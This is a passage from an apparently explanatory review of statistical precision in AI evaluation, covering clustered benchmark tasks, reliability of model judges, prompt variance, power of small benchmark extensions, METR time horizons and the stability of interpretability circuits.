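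Pilot data from 15 other school problems predicted the loss of precision well. The predicted standard deviation with ten templates was 3.49 times as large as with 100, and the measured ratio was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of dividing the data, and errors in single predictions ranged from −13 to +16 per cent. The simple design effect predicted a ratio of only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas each 100-template test used 35 to 75 per cent of those available at each difficulty level. A sample that takes a large share of a finite pool varies less, so Qiu multiplied the between-template variance by 1 minus the share taken.

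SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, and Qiu used the published results of 129 systems on it. The median ρ was only 0.034. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories raised the standard deviation to 9.0 points, from 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500. This is equivalent to cutting the random sample from 40 tasks to 26. The results of ten systems were enough to predict this loss of precision for a typical other system to within 3 per cent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories, and three systems were nearly as good. At a cost ratio of 20, the allocation formula gives about 24 tasks per repository, but only about 3 variants per mathematics template.

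The last column of the table comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole templates at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and uses the spread of the resulting averages as the interval. On SWE-bench, drawing repositories instead of templates gave a coverage of 91 per cent with eight repositories, 82 per cent with four, 53 per cent with two and zero with one. With only one repository, every draw is the same, so the interval has no width. With two, a draw can only contain both or one of them twice, which gives very little information about the other ten repositories.

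The missing information has to come from outside the test. Qiu multiplied the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, using ρ from the pilot. On the tests with few sources, this raised coverage to 93–98 per cent for GSM-Symbolic and 94–95 per cent for SWE-bench. The correction failed for another common score, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage for that score was only 76 per cent with ten templates.

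As the MATH-500 example showed, a team may not need more groups even when the fit is good. The same correction raised coverage there from 58 to 95 per cent, but the ordinary interval reached 99 per cent without it when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels was fixed. Balancing the mix uses almost none of the budget, so a team should do it first and then estimate ρ from the variation that remains. On SWE-bench, adjusting the scores for task difficulty lowered the standard deviation to about 5.5 points, even with a single repository.

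### Benchmarks that a language model marks

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) ran a G-study of model judges with about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a new set that Anand chose to separate good systems from bad ones.

A judge who is strict with everyone doesn't affect a comparison, but one who favours particular systems does. Write P for the variance from such preferences. With j judges it contributes P/j to the error, however many questions they mark. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the other error terms vanish and the reliability approaches a ceiling of

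S/(S + P).

The ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable. The panel of nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel. The table also shows how many judges are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional standard, with 30 questions and three runs.

| Questions from | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed |
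|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

The estimated ceiling for one current judge on MT-Bench is 0.798, just below the 0.8 standard. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be above or below the standard.

Improving the scoring method can be a better use of the budget than adding judges. When Anand used MT-Bench's instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling for a matched panel of eight judges rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

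The ceiling rose to 0.986 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving a score. That figure comes from only 11 systems and four judges, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.93, is high. The method has a serious bias, however, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind, so researchers need to run both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

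Anand also calculated how to divide a fixed number of calls when judges give scores. With 120 calls on MT-Bench, the best design had 30 questions, four judges and one run. With 1,080 calls, it had 108 questions, ten judges and still one run.

To audit current practice, Anand found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, drew 320 at random and could code 312 of them. Of these, 227 used a model as a judge to compare systems.

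| What the paper reports | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| The name of the judge model | 91% |
| The number of questions | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 20% |
| Control of the order of answers | 16% |

A language model did the coding, and it agreed with a human coder on 88 per cent of the entries in a sample of 30 papers.

Anand recovered 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0-to-5 scale. All were smaller than 0.54 points, which Anand gives as the minimum detectable difference for one judge and the benchmark's 80 questions. That threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so a test would detect a true difference of that size only about half the time, and 80 per cent power would require a difference of about 0.77 points. However, the threshold comes from the nine-judge panel and the less effective scoring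 method. It also allows for a change of judge, so a paper that claims only that one named judge prefers its system can support that claim with a smaller difference. The 17 improvements may therefore be real, but few would support a claim about judges in general.

### Prompt variants

The wording of the instructions is another facet. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that its effect differed greatly across several benchmarks.

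In Messing's analysis of 141 answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judges made up 44 per cent of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers made up another 17 per cent. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5 per cent, but differences in how the judges reacted to the wording added 12 per cent. Moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five prompts and eight runs would gain only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost. Three judges are very few to estimate the variance between judges, but the judge-related share stayed between 68 and 83 per cent when Messing left out any one of them.

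MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, and prompt wording for 2.7 per cent. In the D-study, the budget therefore went to new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and only then to new wordings. With larger budgets, this allocation roughly halved the error compared with using a single wording.

The 2.7 per cent figure depends on which prompts the study includes. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the answers to it were cut off as a result. If those answers had counted as wrong, the prompt share would have been 70 per cent. Leaving out a faulty prompt is reasonable, but a D-study can only plan for the kinds of prompt in the G-study, so a team that expects users to write careless prompts should include some in the G-study.

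Messing treats scaffolds as prompt variants too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Those intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs.

### Planning from a small pilot

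All of these plans require variance estimates, and B is usually the hardest to estimate because a pilot rarely has many structures. With five structures and normally distributed averages, the 95 per cent interval for B runs from about a third to eight times the estimate. With 15 structures, it runs from about half to two and a half times the estimate.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they plan trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. In *Is a pilot study useful*, Kerry, Eldridge and colleagues simulated a trial that needed 34 groups of 50 patients. Half of the five-group pilots suggested 27 groups or fewer, one in ten suggested 10 or fewer, and one in ten suggested 59 or more. *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2016), by the same team, concludes that pilots will usually be too small to set the size of the main trial and tend to make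 it too small as well.

Small G-studies of AI models can be just as imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.25 for safety rankings of five models across four scaffolds and four benchmarks, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Its D-study projects a reliability of 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, but given such imprecise data, that projection could be far off in either direction.

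A wrong estimate of ρ matters more for the size of a study than for how its budget is divided. Suppose a team with the budget of 600 expects ρ to be 0.2 and chooses ten tasks from each of 20 structures. If ρ is really 0.7, the standard error will be 8.8 points, close to the 8.1 that the best division would give. But the team expected 5.4 points, which would require 52 structures at ten tasks each and a budget of about 1,560. A cautious team therefore uses a high but plausible ρ to calculate the number of structures, and doesn't worry much about the exact number of tasks in each.

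Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. When the pilot used only six school problems, the predictions for GSM-Symbolic were off by between −38 and +20 per cent. The pilot with 15 took 2,560 model calls, while a single 100-problem test took 1,600, so a pilot is worth running only if the team reuses its estimate of ρ for many tests. A team can use earlier results on the same benchmark without making new calls, but ρ differs between systems as well as between benchmarks. On SWE-bench it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90 per cent of systems, so a team should estimate ρ again from its own results before it reports an interval.

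## How much can a small benchmark extension show?

A team with a result on one benchmark often adds between 5 and 50 tasks from another field to check whether the result holds there. An extension this small can detect only very large differences. The calculations below assume the best case, in which every new task has a different structure. If several tasks share a template, the extension provides even less evidence, as Qiu's tests with few templates showed.

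### The number of paired tasks

Suppose two agents each attempt the same n tasks once. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't show which agent is better. Let d be the share of tasks on which the agents' results differ, and δ the true gap between their success rates.

1. Score a task +1 if only the first agent passes it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates δ.
2. The squared score is 1 on a share d of the tasks and 0 on the rest, so the variance of the score is d − δ².
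3. The standard error of the average is √((d − δ²)/n).
4. For 80 per cent power, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × √((d − δ²)/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (d − δ²)/δ².

If the gap is 20 points and the agents differ on 40 per cent of tasks, the team needs about 71 tasks. It needs about 227 if the gap is 10 points and the agents differ on 30 per cent of tasks, and about 776 if the gap is 5 points and they differ on 25 per cent.

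How many fewer tasks a study needs when both agents attempt the same ones depends on d. Suppose one agent passes 60 per cent of tasks and the other 40 per cent. If they attempted separate sets, each set would need 94 tasks. If they attempt the same tasks but their successes are unrelated, they differ on 52 per cent of them (d = 0.52), and the formula again gives 94. But agents usually find the same tasks hard, which lowers d. The number of tasks needed falls to 71 at d = 0.4 and to 42 at d = 0.25. A team can estimate d from the two agents' results on the original benchmark, although d may be different in a new field.

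### What 10 to 50 tasks can detect

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is too optimistic for small samples. The exact version of McNemar's test avoids this by applying the sign test from the earlier section to only the tasks on which the agents differ. With fewer than six such tasks, a two-sided test can't give a significant result, even if one agent wins them all. If two agents differ on 40 per cent of tasks, a ten-task extension will contain about four such tasks, which is too few.

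The table gives the smallest gap that each design would detect with 80 per cent power, rounded up to a whole number of points. An agent "wins" a task when it passes and the other agent fails.

| Tasks | Weaker agent never wins: formula | Weaker agent never wins: exact test | Weaker agent wins 10% of tasks: formula | Weaker agent wins 10% of tasks: exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 68 | 59 | None |
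| 20 | 29 | 37 | 42 | 54 |
| 30 | 21 | 26 | 34 | 40 |
| 50 | 14 | 16 | 25 | 29 |

"None" means that no gap is large enough. Ten tasks give only 74 per cent power even when the weaker agent wins 10 per cent of them and the stronger one wins the other 90 per cent.

Many extensions report only that the new tasks "show the same pattern", which can easily happen by chance. Suppose the true gap between two agents is 20 points and their results differ on 40 per cent of tasks. The better agent will lead on a ten-task extension 79 per cent of the time, but the difference will be statistically significant less than 3 per cent of the time. If there is no true gap, the agent that led on the original benchmark will still lead on the extension about 40 per cent of the time. The same agent is therefore only about twice as likely to lead again when there is a true gap of 20 points as when there is none.

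### More runs of the same tasks

When new tasks are expensive, researchers may run each existing task many times instead. Suppose the true gap between two agents has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, and random variation in a single run adds a variance of 0.15 for each agent.

| Design | Runs per agent | Smallest detectable average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 run each | 10 | 62 |
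| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 100 | 35 |
| 10 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 30 |
| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 40 | 28 |

The first few repeats help a lot here because single runs are noisy, but no number of repeats on ten tasks is as good as one run on each of 40 tasks.

### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95 per cent interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They knew the true success rate in each simulation, so they could count how often the interval contained it. The interval did so only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

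They compared it with several alternatives. The bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 for success rates, was accurate at every size. So was a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The Clopper-Pearson interval was safe but wider than necessary. These are the intervals for an agent that passes 8 or all 10 of ten tasks:

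| Method | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 55 to 105% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 49 to 94% | 72 to 100% |
| Bayesian | 48 to 94% | 72 to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 44 to 97% | 69 to 100% |

After a perfect score, the usual method leaves no uncertainty at all, because the estimated variance is zero.

The simple Wilson and Bayesian formulas assume that questions are independent. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate. A Bayesian method that used paired results was also the best way to compare two AI models on the same questions. These tests favoured the Bayesian methods because the simulated success rates came from the same distributions that the methods assumed. In further tests with other distributions,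 the Bayesian intervals were still generally at least as accurate as the usual ones.

A better interval is still wide if the sample is small. An agent that passes 8 times out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to well over 90 per cent.

### FIRE-Bench: ten tasks from two new fields

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rediscover published findings in machine learning. An agent receives a paper's research question, but not its methods or conclusions, and must design and run its own experiments. The agent's score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of its claims that match the paper's findings with the share of those findings that it recovers. The 30 core tasks come from papers about the behaviour of language models.

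Wang and colleagues added ten tasks to see whether their results held in other fields, five from computer vision research and five from neural network analysis. They ran three of their four agents on these tasks, three times each, and left out Claude Code because of its cost. They report that all three averages were below 25, "confirming that limited rediscovery success and unreliable execution are domain-general", but their table lists one of them as 30.2. The 95 per cent intervals below treat each task as one observation.

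| Agent | Core, 30 tasks | Extension, 10 tasks | Interval for the extension | Vision, 5 tasks | Network analysis, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 31.9 | 23.4 | 7 to 40 | 14.9 | 31.9 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 37.9 | 13.3 | 3 to 23 | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 41.9 | 30.2 | 15 to 46 | 19.7 | 40.8 |

The extension supports the modest claim that these agents would probably average less than 50 on similar tasks, if the ten tasks are typical of their fields. All three intervals are below 50, and Wang and colleagues elsewhere describe a score below 50 as "limited" success.

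The extension doesn't show that the agents do equally well in every field. In network analysis, two of the three agents' averages are close to their core averages, while in vision all three are much lower. But five tasks are too few to interpret these differences. The interval for Codex in network analysis runs from 7 to 75. A single task also strongly affects Codex's average for the whole extension. Codex scored 87.4 on a task about whether neural networks learn examples in the same order, and without that task its average would fall to 23.9.

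OpenHands with GPT-5 is the only agent whose score fell significantly, by about 25 points. It scored zero in all three runs of three network-analysis tasks. Wang and colleagues report that it exceeded a 60-minute budget on three of the five tasks in that group, so slow experiments may partly explain the fall. It also dropped from second place to third, behind OpenHands with o4-mini, but that could easily be chance. The o4-mini version did better on five tasks, worse on four and the same on one, and its average lead was 10 points, with an interval from −10 to 31.

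Wang and colleagues cite scores with large standard deviations, such as 33.3 ± 47.1 for OpenHands with o4-mini on one task, as evidence of unreliable execution. One perfect run and two zeros would produce that score. It is good evidence that the agent is inconsistent on that task, but it doesn't show how scores vary between fields. All the tasks, old and new, concern machine learning, so "domain-general" covers many fields that the extension didn't sample. Most of the runs date from August 2025, and current agents may score much higher.

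### GSM-Symbolic: a large extension with a small core

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 variants, but it compares a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on only 100 original problems. In the reanalysis described earlier, Długosz and colleagues found a significant change in 8 of 20 models.

Only one of the eight results remains significant after correcting for testing 20 models at once. That result is for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, whose accuracy fell from 60.0 per cent on the originals to 39.7 per cent on the variants. Yet 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points.

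Eight significant results out of 20 are consistent with a modest drop in all the models. The p-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 to 4 points for many of the models, so a test would detect a true drop of 5.3 points only about 30 per cent of the time. If every model had a true drop of that size, about six of the 20 results would be significant. Writing more variants wouldn't reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from having only 100 originals.

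The 19 drops are not independent confirmations either, because all the models faced the same larger numbers in the variants. When Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic, phi-2's accuracy was 63.0 per cent on the originals and 66.6 per cent on the variants. Its earlier drop therefore probably came from arithmetic with the larger numbers rather than from a failure to understand the problems.

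The remaining evidence shows that models generally tend to score lower on these variants, and that one model's score drops by a large amount. This doesn't support the original study's conclusion that language models lack genuine reasoning, because at least part of the drop has a simpler explanation.

### METR: adding tasks where they are most informative

METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January by adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

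METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. According to a METR note from March 2026, each task is also weighted by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks has three times the weight of a family with only one task.

These are the estimates for three models, in minutes, with 95 per cent intervals:

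| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Upper end ÷ lower end, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.4 and 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 and 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | 11.5 and 4.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios like these, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shrank by 40 per cent. Adding 34 per cent more tasks would normally shrink an interval by only 14 per cent. The interval shrank more than that because METR doubled the number of long tasks, where a strong model reaches its limit. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed. That model could complete tasks of about an hour, so it would fail most eight-hour tasks, and adding more of them does little to locate its limit. A small extension can therefore be valuable if a team knows which tasks are scarce.

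METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. But 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old set, some in revised form, which makes this agreement weaker evidence for the old estimates. A stricter test would estimate the horizons from the 73 new tasks alone. Enlarging the set also shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons for models released since 2023, from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no strict rule for choosing them.

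Models soon became too capable for the larger set to measure reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks were left to establish an upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest enlargement on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

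Measuring higher levels of reliability would take many more tasks. In another note, from January 2026, METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. That is close to the 299 failure-free trials needed to show that a failure rate is below 1 per cent.

The bootstrap also leaves out errors in the human times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human times widens the intervals by 14 per cent, and that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Human time also doesn't always track how difficult a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI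 systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon can therefore mean a small or a large improvement, depending on where on the scale it occurs.

### Running only part of a benchmark

Some teams run only part of a benchmark, rather than extending it, to save money. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used published results to measure how often a partial run leads to the same decision as the full benchmark. Huang took two systems with complete results, revealed their task results in many random orders, and checked what an evaluator would have concluded at each point.

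The evaluator can conclude that system A is better than system B, conclude that it isn't, or leave the comparison unresolved. In the main version, a conclusion requires at least 95 per cent of bootstrap resamples to agree with it. The tasks revealed so far must also cover every group in the benchmark, such as every code repository, roughly in proportion to its size. Huang calls a fraction of the tasks sufficient if it meets all of these conditions:

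- No more than 5 per cent of the cases where A is really ahead on the full benchmark lead to the wrong conclusion, and likewise for the cases where it isn't.
- No more than 5 per cent of cases lead to a conclusion before the tasks cover every group.
- No more than 25 per cent of comparisons remain unresolved.

The third condition prevents a method from looking accurate just because it leaves out the difficult comparisons. The results below are about which system scores higher, however small the lead.

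| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of systems | Sufficient fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 153 | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 6 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | About 496 | 78 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | About 300 | 276 | None up to 95% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep wrong conclusions and gaps in coverage within the limits, but 56 per cent of comparisons were unresolved. With 95 per cent of the tasks, 27 per cent were still unresolved. Most of these are probably near ties, since one system leads by 5 points or less on the full benchmark in 76 of the 276 pairs (28 per cent). The bootstrap treats the tasks as a sample from a much larger population, so leads that small stay unresolved even when only 15 tasks are missing.

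How large a fraction is enough also depends on the rules. If A has to lead by more than 5 points, 55 per cent of SWE-bench Lite is enough, and a required lead of more than 10 points lowers that to 35 per cent. If each repository is allowed to fall one task short of its share, 75 per cent is enough even for the smallest leads. A fixed rule such as "run a quarter of the tasks" would therefore work for some benchmarks and decisions but not others.

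The choice of tasks matters too. On tau-bench, running just the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5 per cent as much as running them all, but those tasks never covered all three required domains and led to several wrong conclusions. These results are the least certain because they come from only four systems.

A team that wants only an approximate ranking can use fewer tasks, as Shi and colleagues did with three per benchmark. Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* also looks for small sets of tasks that preserve rankings. But a partial run's ranking can correlate highly with the full ranking and still put many neighbouring systems in the wrong order. If it swaps first and second place, third and fourth, and so on through a list of 20 systems, it gets ten neighbouring pairs wrong and still has a rank correlation of 0.985.

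### Why agreement with the full benchmark says little about new tasks

In Huang's analysis, the full benchmark's result counts as the correct answer, so a run of all the tasks would match it perfectly even if the benchmark were a poor sample of the work people want agents to do.

Suppose two systems differ on 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a team runs 446 of the 496. The measured gap will typically be within 0.8 points of the gap on the full benchmark, because only 50 tasks are missing. But its standard error as an estimate of the gap on new tasks of the same kind is 2.6 points. Running the last 50 tasks would remove the error in estimating the full-benchmark gap, but would only reduce the standard error for new tasks to 2.5 points. Even that figure assumes that the tasks are independent and typical of software repair, although they come from just 12 repositories.

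Huang states that the analysis does not estimate performance on future tasks. For AppWorld, a sufficient fraction of 15 per cent means that about 88 of the 585 tasks usually lead to the same decision as the full set. It doesn't mean that 88 tasks are enough for a general claim about app-using agents, or that a new benchmark in another field could be as small.

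## How stable is an interpretability finding when its inputs change?

A finding about a model's internals depends on which inputs the researchers ran, just as a benchmark score depends on which tasks they chose. Interpretability papers often use a single set of sentences to find the circuit of components behind a behaviour. A second set of sentences for the same task would often lead to a different circuit. Researchers can check for this before asking whether the circuit also explains other tasks or models.

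### How researchers find a circuit

In a common test task called Greater-Than, a language model continues the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". A model that respects chronology should put most of its probability on numbers above 73, so the score is the probability of those numbers minus the probability of the others. Researchers pair this sentence with an altered one in which the war starts in 1901, which removes the constraint. They then look for the parts of the model that respond to the difference:

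1. They run the model on both sentences and store the value that each component passes to each later one.
2. They run the original sentence again, but replace the value on one connection with the value from the altered sentence.
3. They record the change in the score. This is the connection's effect for this pair of sentences.
4. They repeat this for every connection and every pair, and average each connection's effects over the pairs.
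5. They keep the connections with the largest average effects, positive or negative, and discard any that lead nowhere.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many circuit studies use, has 32,491 connections, so the exact calculation for 1,000 pairs takes about 65 million runs. Most studies therefore use a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the difference between a connection's two values by how sensitive the score is to small changes in that value. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity over several points between the two sentences.

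Sampling error enters in step 4, because other sentences would give slightly different averages. In step 5, those small differences can determine whether a connection is kept or dropped. Suppose a team uses 100 pairs and keeps connections with an average effect above 0.10. Suppose also that the standard deviation of each connection's effect across pairs equals its true average. A connection with a true average of 0.12 will enter the circuit about 95 per cent of the time, one with 0.10 half the time, and one with 0.08 less than 1 per cent of the time.

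The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten connections that share eight have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. Borderline connections can lower the index a lot even when the strongest connections stay the same. If ten strong connections always appear in the circuit and 20 borderline ones each appear half the time, two circuits will typically share 15 connections out of 25, for an index of 0.6.

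### Three tasks, three models and 100 resamples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change in practice. They used Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model reads that Mary and John went for a walk and John gave an apple to someone, and it should name Mary. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of the latter that Meta trained to follow instructions.

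In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection often varied between sentence pairs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When the effect was estimated with EAP, a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds further variation. To estimate an average effect with a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean, a team would need 100 pairs with exact calculation and at least 400 with EAP.

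They then used EAP-IG to find circuits in 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, in newly generated datasets and in paraphrased ones. These are the average Jaccard indices:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
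| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The gap between the first two columns may have little to do with robustness, although Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. Bootstrapping imitates drawing new datasets of the same size, so the two columns should be about equal if the datasets are otherwise alike. The circuits also differ in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 per cent of inputs, compared with 15 per cent for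 circuits from new datasets. The datasets therefore probably differ in size or variety.

A high index doesn't guarantee a good circuit either. GPT-2 small's perfect score for subject-verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single connection. Apart from GPT-2 small's circuits for indirect objects, the next most stable bootstrap circuits were the two Llama models' circuits for subject-verb agreement, but these disagreed with the full model on at least 75 per cent of inputs.

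Analysis settings can matter even more than the inputs. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Part of this low overlap comes from the difference in size, since circuits of 28 and 10 connections can't have an index above 0.36. On indirect objects, two other settings gave circuits with one connection in common and an index of 0.071. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of disagreement by counting how often each connection appears across a range of settings, then classifying connections as core, contingent or noise.

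### The 0.8 bar

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size must share about 89 per cent of their connections to reach 0.8. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the circuit with a single connection passes.

The bar guards against publishing a list of connections that depends heavily on which sentences happened to be in the dataset. But how hard it is to meet depends on the size of the circuits. Two circuits of seven connections that share six have an index of 0.75 and fail, while two circuits that each contain a random 90 per cent of a model's connections have an index of about 0.82 and pass. Researchers can allow for this by also reporting the index for random circuits of the same size.

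Passing the threshold is not evidence about other tasks, because a resample contains only sentences already in the dataset. If all 1,000 sentences follow one template about wars and dates, every resample does too, and the circuit could score 0.95 without being tested on any other template.

A claim about what an intervention does can hold up even when the index is too low to support a claim about particular connections. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in the model Gemma-2-2B to compute a direction for pushing the model's activations so that it produces less toxic or less sycophantic text. The circuits from two samples of examples had an index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the resulting directions were nearly the same (cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 is identical) and changed behaviour in nearly the same way. Two samples are very few, so this is only an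 illustration.

### When more inputs help

If instability comes from sampling error, more inputs should reduce it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image classifiers became steadily more consistent as the number of images grew.

A less noisy estimate of each effect can also make circuits more stable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every step between the altered and original sentences the same weight, even though a connection's value may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the value changes. Across four sets of 1,000 inputs drawn from about 10,000, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

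But neither remedy works if the model uses different circuits for different wordings. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb sentences in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Averaging over more sentences from both groups would produce a stable circuit that describes neither group. This may also be why Méloux and colleagues saw so much overlap between paraphrased datasets, since averages over similar mixtures of templates can agree even if the circuits for individual templates differ.

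Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. This conclusion goes further than their data. There may be endless templates, but if a few groups cover most of them, researchers can describe one circuit for each group.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against small changes to the dataset. They run the circuit search 1,000 times, deleting inputs at random each time, and keep only the components that nearly every search selects. They prove that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, the result would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to a certain number of inputs. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, this made circuits 38 to 75 per cent smaller without any loss of accuracy on similar sentences. But with the default settings for image models, the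 guarantee covers a change to only one image, and the most it covers in any reported result is 59. Switching to a new template would be a much larger change, because it would replace every sentence in the dataset.

### When several circuits fit equally well

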